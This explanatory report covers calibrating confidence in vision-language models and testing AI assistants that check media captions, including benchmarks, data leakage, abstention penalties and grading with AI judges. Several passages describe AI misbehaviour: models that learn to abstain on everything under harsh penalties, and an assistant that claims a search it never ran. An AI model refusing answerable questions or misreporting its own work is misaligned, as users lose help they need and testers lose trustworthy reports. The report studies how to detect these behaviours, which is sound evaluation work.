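A single confidence score doesn't show which part of an investigation is weak. For example, a flood video might include a blurred road sign for Palencia, a city in northern Spain. A model could misread the sign as "Valencia", recall the floods there in October 2024 and conclude that the clip may show them. Its reasoning would be sound, but its reading of the sign would be wrong.

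Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, a paper from April 2026, train a model to describe what it sees, reason from that description and give a separate confidence for each step. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two:

overall confidence = 2 × visual × reasoning ÷ (visual + reasoning)

If the model gives its reading of the sign 0.3 and its reasoning 0.9, the overall confidence is their harmonic mean, 0.54 ÷ 1.2 = 0.45. An ordinary average would be 0.60. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score, so good reasoning can't fully make up for a doubtful reading. The assistant can also use the separate scores to choose its next step. When visual confidence is low, it should zoom in on the sign or ask for a sharper copy before searching for more news about Valencia.

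The harmonic mean is a convenient rule rather than a law of probability. In this example it gives 0.45, although the model's estimated chance of having read the sign correctly is only 0.3. Training has to correct this by adjusting the scores until the overall confidence matches how often the answers are right.

The reward has three parts: one for a correct answer, a Brier term for the overall confidence and another for the visual confidence. The third part needs some measure of whether the model saw the image correctly, and the training data has no labels for that. Xiao and colleagues estimate it from two signals:

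- **Dependence on the image.** They hide 80% of the image at random and measure how much this changes the model's probabilities for the words of its description. A large change suggests that the description came from the image.
- **Certainty about the words.** They check whether the model strongly favoured the words it chose or found several others almost as likely.

This estimate ranked a correct description above an incorrect one about 75% of the time when Gemini 3 Pro judged 1,500 image descriptions. It could easily miss the Palencia error, because a model can base its answer on the image, with high confidence, and still misread a P as a V.

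Xiao and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on 12,000 visual questions and tested them on 13 collections, mostly maths, geometry and logic problems with pictures:

| Model | Measure | Before training | Best competing method | VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Accuracy | 51.6% | 70.4% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Calibration error | 0.421 | 0.167 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Accuracy | 61.0% | 73.1% | 76.1% |
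| Qwen3-VL-8B | Calibration error | 0.401 | 0.171 | 0.071 |

Simply asking for two scores instead of one barely reduced the calibration error, from 0.167 to 0.164. The improvement came from training the visual score. In another test, Xiao and colleagues removed the images from a set of maths problems. The trained 4B model's average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.22, compared with a fall from 0.93 to 0.70 before training. An assistant needs to lower its confidence in the same way when a link fails and it never sees the user's video.

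These results come from general visual questions, most of which have one answer that the model can work out from the picture. Checking a caption usually requires evidence from outside the picture, and neither score measures whether a web page is reliable or a search was thorough. An assistant would probably need a third score for the evidence it retrieved, and nobody has shown that the method can be extended to produce one.

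### Confidence that ignores the reasoning

In September 2026, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, reported that a model's stated confidence barely depends on the reasoning before it, even after this training. They replaced one part of a response at a time with a different version, then checked whether the model's confidence changed. The table shows how often it hardly did, across four sets of maths problems with pictures:

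| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | The same model after VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | About 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Final answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The model's confidence fell slightly as more of the response was hidden from it, but rose when all of it was hidden. After VL-Calibration, 57% of the responses contained a phrase expressing doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck", but confidence did not consistently drop after these phrases.

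Some of this insensitivity may be reasonable. The model could still see the question and the picture, so it could have ignored a bad description and judged the problem for itself. Two different answers may also be equally wrong and deserve the same low confidence. Another test addresses this second possibility by comparing a correct version of each part with a flawed one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 4B model's confidence was on average only 0.053 higher for the correct version, slightly less than the 0.059 gap before training.

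This doesn't undermine the finding that VL-Calibration reduces calibration error, which Yang and colleagues reproduced. A model can be well calibrated by recognising which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Suppose an assistant judges 70% of flood captions correctly and always says it is 70% sure. It is perfectly calibrated, and a user who checks many flood captions would have a fair idea of how often it is right.

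But the assistant would state the same confidence whether it had read the sign correctly or misread it. The finding therefore weakens the case for using stated confidence to catch a mistake in a particular investigation, which was the reason for separating the two scores. It is also a reason to expect stated confidence to be less accurate on new kinds of footage, where the old success rates no longer apply.

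The study covers small open models without search tools, and mostly tests maths. A larger model might pay more attention to a dated web page than these models paid to their own reasoning, but developers would have to test that. Damani and colleagues gave a model questions with and without the paragraphs it needed to answer them, which suggests a way to train models to base their confidence on evidence. Developers could pair solved captions with copies that lack the decisive page. The two versions look alike until the model reads the evidence, so it can't earn the full Brier reward by recognising the type of case.

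### Other sources of confidence

Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each question twice and abstain if the answers were inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four. It also reduced the number of right answers, so a test that counts only those would make the method look harmful. When the scoring gave credit for abstaining, the method improved every model's score.

Agreement between runs is weak evidence if every run makes the same mistake. A model that searches using a written description of a damaged kitchen may find the same wrong war each time. The runs should therefore start from different video frames or use different search engines. Developers can also add up a model's confidence in answers that can't all be true. If it is 70% sure of Glasgow in one run and 70% sure of Tel Aviv in another, the total is 140%, so at least one figure is too high. Damani and colleagues found that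 such totals often exceeded 100% on unfamiliar questions, even after calibration training.

**Confidence tied to listed evidence.** A program could use the saved record to sort each verdict by its strongest support (a dated earlier copy, a matched street or only a resemblance), instead of asking the model how sure it is. Developers would measure how often each type of verdict had been right in past cases and use that rate as the confidence. This would ensure that the confidence depends on the recorded evidence, but it would be coarse, and it would be wrong whenever the model had recorded a false match.

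To check whether an answer relies on a detail in the picture, the assistant can blur that detail and ask again. If the model still reads "Valencia" after the sign has become illegible, the answer didn't come from the sign. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tried this with six models on general visual questions. Blurring hardly changed the output on 40% to 97% of the questions, depending on the model and test. Some of those answers were still right, and in 10 of 18 comparisons the model's probability for its answer predicted errors better than any measure that included the blur test. Blurring is therefore useful for checking one disputed detail but isn't a general measure of confidence.

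Damani and colleagues also trained a second model, a checker, to predict whether the first model's answers were right. On familiar questions, the checker's calibration error was 0.07, against 0.03 for the model trained with the Brier reward. On maths, the checker was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because the checker is also a large model, every answer takes more computation. For captions, a checker should see the pages and images as well as the first model's account of them, or it may approve a persuasive description of a page that the first model misread.

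### When a model learns to refuse everything

A harsh penalty can teach a model never to answer. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made it abstain on all of them. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training but only about 10% later.

Suppose a model is initially right 60% of the time and the penalty k for a wrong answer is 3. Answering earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 on average, while abstaining earns 0, so the model learns to abstain before it can improve. Training can then get stuck, because a method such as GRPO learns nothing from a case when every attempt abstains. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* analyses this kind of collapse, and its repair resembles the method of Damani and colleagues, in which the model always gives an answer and states its confidence. The assistant can then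 replace a low-confidence answer with "not established" before the user sees it.

*TIAR* (2026) lets the model abstain but varies the reward for doing so from case to case. If p is the share of the model's other answers to the same question that were right, the reward for abstaining is 1 − 2p. That is −0.5 when three out of four were right and 0.5 when only one was. This discourages the model from abstaining on questions it can answer. With captions, though, a model that guesses between "true" and "false" will be right about half the time, so p would be about 0.5 even for a case it can't solve. Developers should count an answer as right only if the evidence supported the verdict.

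Detecting excessive refusal requires knowing which cases a model refuses, not just how often it abstains and how accurate its answers are. A model that answers one case in a hundred and gets it right has perfect accuracy on the cases it answers. In the logic experiment, models with moderate penalties abstained on roughly 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones, which is the pattern developers should want.

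For captions, easy cases could be those whose saved search results include an identical, reliably dated copy from before the event, and hard cases could be the same ones with that page removed. Suppose two models are each tested on 50 easy and 50 hard cases, and each abstains on 40. The first abstains on two easy cases and 38 hard ones, while the second abstains on 20 of each, so the second hasn't learned when to abstain. Developers should also include easy cases with true captions, because a model can otherwise learn to reject false captions confidently and answer "not established" to everything else.

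## Evaluating an assistant's verification

RED-DOT, a system that compares a photo and its caption with evidence from the web, classified 90.3% of captions correctly on NewsCLIPpings, a widely used test. Tonglet and colleagues then ran it on 5Pils-OOC, which they had used to test COVE. This dataset contains 624 fact-checked photos, each with one true and one false caption. RED-DOT classified only 46.8% of those captions correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

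Other systems' performance dropped almost as much. AITR comes from the same research group as RED-DOT, and SNIFFER explains what is wrong with a caption.

| System | NewsCLIPpings | Real photos | True captions accepted, real photos | False captions rejected, real photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED-DOT | 90.3% | 46.8% | 42.8% | 50.8% |
| AITR | 93.5% | 52.6% | 81.4% | 23.9% |
| SNIFFER | 88.4% | 56.3% | 86.4% | 26.1% |

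### What NewsCLIPpings measured

Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), in *NewsCLIPpings*, wanted a large test in which nobody had altered either the picture or the text. They took photos and captions from the *Guardian*, the BBC, *USA Today* and the *Washington Post*, and gave each caption a photo that belonged to a different one. They chose the wrong photo in four ways:

- the photo that best fits the caption according to CLIP, a model that measures how well pictures and text match
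- a photo whose own caption has a similar meaning but names other people and places
- a photo of the same person on a different occasion
- a photo of the same kind of scene at a different event

Every caption appears twice, once with its own photo and once with the wrong one, so a model can't succeed by reading the caption alone. This fixed a weakness in an earlier test, TamperedNews, which was built by swapping names in the text. In one part of TamperedNews, a model had to choose which of two articles belonged with a picture. Luo and colleagues trained a model that saw only the names in the articles, and it chose correctly 96% of the time, compared with 76% for the original system, which also saw the picture.

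The photos were also filtered so that CLIP scored the correct one higher only half the time. A version of CLIP trained on the task then reached about 60% accuracy, so the test looked hard.

Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) found in *Similarity over Factuality* that a simple program could score far higher without checking any facts. Using only the similarity between photo and caption, it was right 80.7% of the time. The filter had used a smaller version of CLIP than this program did, which may be why the filter didn't prevent this result.

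Adding web evidence raised the score to 90.0%. The program searched for the caption to find images and for the photo to find text, then measured how closely the results resembled the originals. Because the true pairs came from four major news sites, the search often returned the same article. The similarity between the photo and the best image found was typically 0.91 for true pairs and 0.69 for mismatched ones. The program only had to learn that close matches mean "true", and one version did well after 710 training examples.

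That rule fails when a false caption fits the picture except for one detail. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the program on VERITE, a smaller dataset that includes real photos whose captions give the wrong person, date or event. The program accepted 89.9% of the true captions but caught only 12.4% of these false ones, for an overall accuracy of 51.2%. A caption with "2023" in place of "2019" is almost identical to the true one, and CLIP barely distinguishes them.

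Tonglet and colleagues found that, on the real photos, RED-DOT and AITR called a caption false whenever the image search had returned any text about the photo. Each photo has a true and a false caption, and the search returns the same text for both, so the two systems rejected the true caption along with the false one.

Shortcuts probably don't explain the whole drop, because for the real photos the systems read web page titles instead of image captions, and some of those pages were in Amharic, Arabic, Hindi or Telugu. But the result on VERITE also suggests that systems rely on shortcuts, and newer tests can have similar flaws. *NepOOC-M* (2026), which covers Nepali and English, reports that the text alone was often enough to find the answer in its dataset, largely because of how the dataset was built.

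### VERITAS and its real claims

VERITAS, a test set by Rothermel and colleagues, contains 25,000 claims that professional fact-checkers have reviewed. The claims are in 54 languages and include 8,692 images and 5,334 videos. They date from the start of 2020 to March 2026, with 1,000 from each quarter, half of them acceptable as presented.

Fact-checkers rarely publish articles about accurate claims, so AI models wrote most of the test's acceptable claims by correcting false ones. A model could in principle learn to recognise the style of these AI-written claims. GPT-5.2 did somewhat better on them than on claims that were true from the start, while Gemini 3 Pro did equally well on both.

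VERITAS rates four properties of a claim:

1. **Authenticity:** whether the media is a real recording.
2. **Context:** whether the media shows what the claim says it shows.
3. **Truth:** whether the text is accurate.
4. **Omission:** whether the claim misleads by leaving something out.

Each rating runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means there isn't enough information. The overall rating is the lowest of the last three. The video of an elephant rescue in India, passed off as flooding in Nepal, would get about +1 for authenticity and −1 for context, so its overall rating would be −1.

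The main measure is the average squared difference between a model's overall rating and the correct one. If the correct rating is −1, the squared error is 0 for an answer of −1, 1 for an answer of 0 and 4 for an answer of +1. A model that always answered 0 would have an error of about 1. Unlike ordinary accuracy, this measure penalizes a confident mistake much more than a cautious one. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash put slightly more claims in the right category than Claude Opus 4.6 (90.5% against 89.6%) but had a higher error (0.275 against 0.183).

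Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error on claims from the first quarter of 2026, both without search (0.453) and with it (0.183). A model that completely reversed one verdict in every 22 and got the rest exactly right would have an error of 0.183.

| Model, with search | All claims | With images | With videos | Text only | Acceptable claims | Misleading claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.183 | 0.134 | 0.210 | 0.196 | 0.161 | 0.202 |
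| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.275 | 0.250 | 0.332 | 0.158 | 0.371 | 0.173 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.353 | 0.271 | 0.437 | 0.313 | 0.544 | 0.166 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.360 | 0.328 | 0.429 | 0.236 | 0.277 | 0.438 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.388 | 0.335 | 0.443 | 0.277 | 0.643 | 0.132 |

Every model in the table did worst on video. This may be partly because Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemma received only a transcript and five frames, or about one frame a minute for a five-minute clip. But the two Gemini models could process the whole video and still did worst on it.

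Many models were also biased towards calling claims misleading. The bias was strongest without search, when Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 1.210 on acceptable claims and 0.049 on misleading ones. Search reduced the gap but didn't eliminate it. Claude with search had no such bias, and Gemma was biased towards calling claims acceptable.

These figures cover all kinds of claims. To test an assistant on miscaptioned media, a researcher could select the claims whose media is rated high for authenticity and low for context. Rothermel and colleagues report results by medium, language and overall rating, but not for these claims. Their search tool returns web pages for up to five queries per claim, and they mention no reverse image search, so the general models may have lacked the most useful tool for checking miscaptioned media.

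The ratings contain errors. Four AI models assigned them after reading each fact-checker's article. People who independently rated about 200 claims chose the same category as the models 97.5% of the time for the overall rating, 91.3% for context and 72.8% for authenticity. Some disagreements came from unclear cases, such as a real screenshot of a fake picture. An assistant that matched human judgment perfectly would still appear to get about one context rating in eleven wrong.

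The published results end with the first quarter of 2026. Companies have released newer models since, so the best current error may well be lower than 0.183. Rothermel and colleagues have committed to adding each new quarter until at least the end of 2028.

### Answers that leak into a test

A test does not measure how well a model investigates if the model already knows the answers. Answers can leak through the model's training data or through pages published after the claim.

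The first kind affects old test sets most. Rothermel and colleagues compared models on claims from before and after their training cutoffs, the dates when their training data ends. Without search, the average error rose from roughly 0.6 before the cutoff to more than 0.8 after it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. Claims with no media showed the same rise, so the growing share of videos doesn't explain it.

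Using only claims from after the cutoff helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 901 English claims from the last quarter of 2025. Each model wrote a fact check of each claim from memory, and the researchers compared its evidence with that in the real fact check. If the two were similar enough on three measures, they flagged the claim as one the model might be able to answer without searching. They flagged 17% of the claims for GPT-5.2 and 29% for Qwen3.5-122B, whose training cutoff is unknown.

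New claims often depend on older facts. One of the flagged claims, from December 2025, was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. That happened in Scarborough in 2022, and the BBC had reported it. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. A model could not have read about that rumour in advance but can reject it using his date of birth and the minimum age for senators.

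The flagged claims inflated the models' scores. With web search, all six models did worse on the claims that He and colleagues had not flagged. Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score fell the most, from 61.22% to 49.88%. The top-ranked model also changed, from Gemini 3 Flash on the flagged claims to GPT-5.2 on the others. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest, at 55.93%, on the 154 claims that no measure flagged for any model.

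That last result is less precise than it looks, because only 19 of the 154 claims were true. The flagged claims may also have been easier to research, since years of news coverage already existed. The two measures based on meaning often disagreed with human judgment about which claims to flag, matching it 76% and 82% of the time on a sample of 180 claims.

An assistant that recognises an old photo reused with a false caption has helped the user, so answering from memory isn't always a fault. But that success doesn't show that the assistant could trace a photo from this morning. A test should therefore include both reused and new media and report the results separately.

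The second kind of leakage occurs when the assistant's search finds the article that settled the claim. To prevent this, Rothermel and colleagues removed every page published after the claim, and Xiao and colleagues excluded the websites they had used to build XFACTA.

### Writing captions for a test of one assistant

A newsroom or developer that wants to know how well one assistant checks captions could start with about 50 photos and clips whose true context is well documented. Each needs a true caption, one with a false place, one with a false date and one that nobody can settle. It also needs a second true caption. Without it, an assistant that always answered "false" would be right about two-thirds of the captions that can be settled. The footage of the October 2025 protest in Boston could have these five captions:

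| Caption | What it tests | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A "No Kings" protest on Boston Common | True place | Confirmed |
| A "No Kings" protest in Grant Park, Chicago | False place | Contradicted |
| A protest in Boston on October 18, 2025 | True date | Confirmed |
| A protest in Boston in August 2017 | False date | Contradicted |
| Most of the people in this crowd had never been to a protest before | Nothing in the footage or the coverage can settle it | Not established |

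With 50 clips, this gives 200 captions that the evidence can confirm or refute and 50 that it can't. Some of those 50 captions should look ordinary, such as a plausible town and date for a flood clip with no landmarks and no earlier copy. Otherwise, an assistant could score well just by spotting the odd captions.

Each false caption is now paired with a true one that differs in one detail, so the tester can also count how often the assistant gets both right. *WorldFact-Bench* (2026) scores pairs of original and edited images this way. One system judged 61.8% of the originals and 48.8% of the edited images correctly, but got both right in only 18.5% of pairs. Random guessing on each image would get both right in 25% of pairs. A system can score below chance if it tends to give both images in a pair the same answer.

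The same person should write all the captions, in the same style and at about the same length. A quick check is to give the assistant the captions without the clips or access to search. If it judges well over half of them correctly, it is getting the answers from their wording or from memory.

Two people should try to determine whether each caption is accurate, using the same tools and limits as the assistant. If neither can, the correct verdict is "not established", whatever the caption's writer intended. The tester should decide in advance how to score borderline answers, such as "partly right" for a caption with the correct city but the wrong year. The clips can be complete recordings, since EVID-Bench already covers misleading cuts and reordered scenes.

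### Limiting what the assistant can find

The assistant should judge each caption under three conditions:

1. **No search.** This shows what the assistant knows or can see for itself.
2. **Search, without fact checks.** The assistant can use any other page from before the claim.
3. **Search, with fact checks.** The assistant can also use fact checks from before the claim.

The improvement from the first condition to the second shows how much the assistant's own investigation adds. Any further improvement shows how much it depends on fact-checkers, who may not have checked a new clip yet.

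Because the tester has invented most of the captions, each clip needs an assumed date for the claim, such as the day after the footage first appeared, and the false captions have to be plausible on that date. The answer can also leak through allowed pages. A newspaper may have updated an old article with a later finding, or a news site may repeat a fact check that the filter has blocked. The safest approach is to save the allowed pages in advance and have someone read those that mention the clip.

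A tester usually can't impose such limits on a consumer app, but can instead use footage from that day's news and ask about it before any fact check appears, as Full Fact did. The right answer may not be known until days later, so the tester should save each response and grade it then.

The tester should still test the app as well as the API, since OpenAI's objection to Full Fact's method would apply to any test of the API alone. The tester should give both versions the same captions in the same week and record the model's name, the date and the settings. A new account with memory turned off stops one conversation from affecting the next.

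Testing an app also reveals the questions to the company that runs it. If the captions later enter a model's training data, a better score next year may only reflect that exposure. The tester should keep the answers private and replace some of the clips each quarter.

### Changing the file, the language and the user's reply

An assistant may judge a clean file correctly and fail on the copy that a user actually has. The tester can repeat each caption with:

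- **different files:** the original, a compressed copy, a screenshot of the post and a link to it
- **different languages:** the same question from fluent speakers of each, with the caption translated too
- **different replies:** no objection, an objection without evidence, and an objection with a useful link

The assistant should also answer each version several times, because Grok sometimes contradicted itself within a minute. Testing every combination of 250 captions, four kinds of file, five languages and three replies, with five repeats of each, would take 75,000 conversations. Changing one thing at a time from a standard version would take 12,500.

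Results are also easier to interpret when a test changes one feature of the false context at a time. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) tests whether false text misleads models about a picture. Its weaker and stronger texts differ in how specific they are, how much they hedge and how firmly they describe the image. As the paper acknowledges, these features all change together, so a difference in the results doesn't show which one mattered.

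When a test item is a link, the tester should first check whether the assistant could open the post. If it couldn't, a verdict based on the caption alone counts as a failure.

To evaluate how an assistant handles objections, it is useful to measure both how often it abandons a right verdict when the user offers no evidence and how often it corrects a wrong one after seeing a good link. The first measure alone would give an excellent score to an assistant that never changes its verdict, even though it would fail to correct its errors.

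### Checking the work behind the verdict

The tester also has to examine the support for each verdict. The strict measure in *EviScene* is a good model for this.

A program can check the links, images and dates in the answer, as it can in training. With API access, it can also compare the answer with the record of tool calls. If the assistant reports a reverse image search that isn't in the record, it made up the search, and the tester should count that as a failure even when the verdict is right.

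Consumer apps often show only part of that record. The tester can then check the cited pages but may be unable to tell whether the assistant searched. In that case, the tester should list the assistant's claim to have searched as unconfirmed instead of assuming it is true or false.

A person still has to decide whether each page supports the answer. Evaluators should separately count right verdicts with good support, right verdicts without it, wrong verdicts, and abstentions.

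### Scoring two assistants

Suppose two assistants review the 200 captions that can be settled. Assistant A gives a verdict on 120 and gets 108 right. Assistant B gives a verdict on all 200 and gets 150 right. A correct verdict earns one point and an abstention earns none.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 108 | 150 |
| Wrong | 12 | 50 |
| No verdict | 80 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 108 | 150 |
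| Score with one point lost per error | 96 | 100 |
| Score with three points lost per error | 72 | 0 |

B scores higher when errors carry no penalty, but A scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 1.1 points per error. By the abstention rule, a penalty of three points suits someone who wants a verdict only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. B is right exactly 75% of the time, so under that penalty its verdicts score no better on average than abstaining. The tester should choose the penalty before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards could let them decide which assistant wins.

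The totals don't show whether A abstained on the right captions, but the tester can check this by looking at how B did on the 80 that A left open. If B got 42 of them right, it did barely better than guessing, and A was right to give no verdict. If B got 75 right, the evidence could settle many of the captions that A declined to answer.

The tester should also report results for true and false captions separately. For the 50 captions that can't be settled, the tester should report the share on which the assistant wrongly gave a verdict.

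### Margins of error

A was right on 90% of the captions it answered, but another 120 captions would probably give a slightly different figure. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of answers)

Assistant A was right on 90% of its 120 answers, so its 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 120), or about 5 percentage points either way. A score of 92% would not be enough to show that another assistant was better.

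The formula assumes that each answer is independent, but answers about the same clip are not. If the assistant mistakes Boston for Chicago, it may get several of the clip's five captions wrong. A answered an average of 2.4 of the settled captions per clip. If the correlation between answers about the same clip were 0.5, the margin would grow to about 7 points. Using more clips would reduce the margin, but halving it would take about four times as many. Running the same clips again would not reduce it, because repeats show only how consistent the assistant is.

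The penalty score has a wider margin of error because each error counts for more. If the answers are independent, A's 72 points have a margin of about 27, and B's zero has a margin of about 48. A's 72-point lead has a margin of about 55, so the lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Reading a calibration curve

To draw a calibration curve, the tester groups answers by stated confidence, as for calibration error, and plots the share of correct answers in each group against that confidence. A perfectly calibrated assistant's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the assistant is too confident, and points above it mean the assistant is too cautious.

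A's 120 answers might look like this:

| Average stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 70 | 66 | 94% |
| 90% | 30 | 26 | 87% |
| 70% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

The 99% group is the most worrying because A made four errors in 70 answers, while an assistant whose 99% confidence is accurate should average fewer than one. A seems too cautious in the 70% group, but this could easily be chance, since the margin of error with 20 answers is more than 17 points either way. A curve drawn from 120 answers can reveal serious overconfidence but not small calibration errors.

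Many consumer apps give no confidence percentages, so the tester can instead measure how often each kind of verdict is right. If "confirmed" is right 95% of the time and "contradicted" only 80%, the assistant needs stronger evidence before it rejects a caption. The tester can also compare the accuracy of plain answers with that of answers containing "probably" or "appears to". If both are equally accurate, users can't tell from the hedging which answers are less reliable.

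### How far to trust an AI judge

Most testers will want another AI model to help grade 12,500 conversations. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, cites an evaluation in which AI judges were right less than 55% of the time and were weakest at verifying evidence. The survey doesn't give the score that guessing would get, and research papers differ from fact checks, but this test needs a reliable judge most for verifying evidence.

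AI models do better on simpler tasks. The four models that rated claims for VERITAS agreed with people on nearly all the overall verdicts, but they were reading articles in which a fact-checker had already explained the answer. A tester can therefore use a model to pick out the verdict in a long reply and compare it with the right one. Asking the model whether a page proves that a clip came from Boston is riskier.

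Even a fairly good judge can understate the difference between two assistants. Suppose it passes 90% of answers with good support and wrongly passes 20% of those without. If 70% of one assistant's answers have good support and 50% of another's do, the judge will pass 69% of the first assistant's answers and 55% of the second's, so the measured gap will be 14 points instead of 20.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this:

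true share = (share the judge passed − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20)

This correction turns 69% back into 70% and 55% back into 50%. The judge's error rates have to come from answers that people have graded, and they may differ between assistants, because one assistant may write more persuasively or come from the same company as the judge. The tester should therefore have people grade a random sample of each assistant's answers, without knowing which assistant wrote them, and calculate the judge's error rates separately for each assistant.

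Two people should grade each answer in the sample, since they may disagree about what a page proves. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* uses GPT-4o-mini as its judge and recommends wider checks by several human annotators. If the two graders often disagree about a caption, the caption or the grading rule is probably unclear, and the tester should fix it before comparing assistants.
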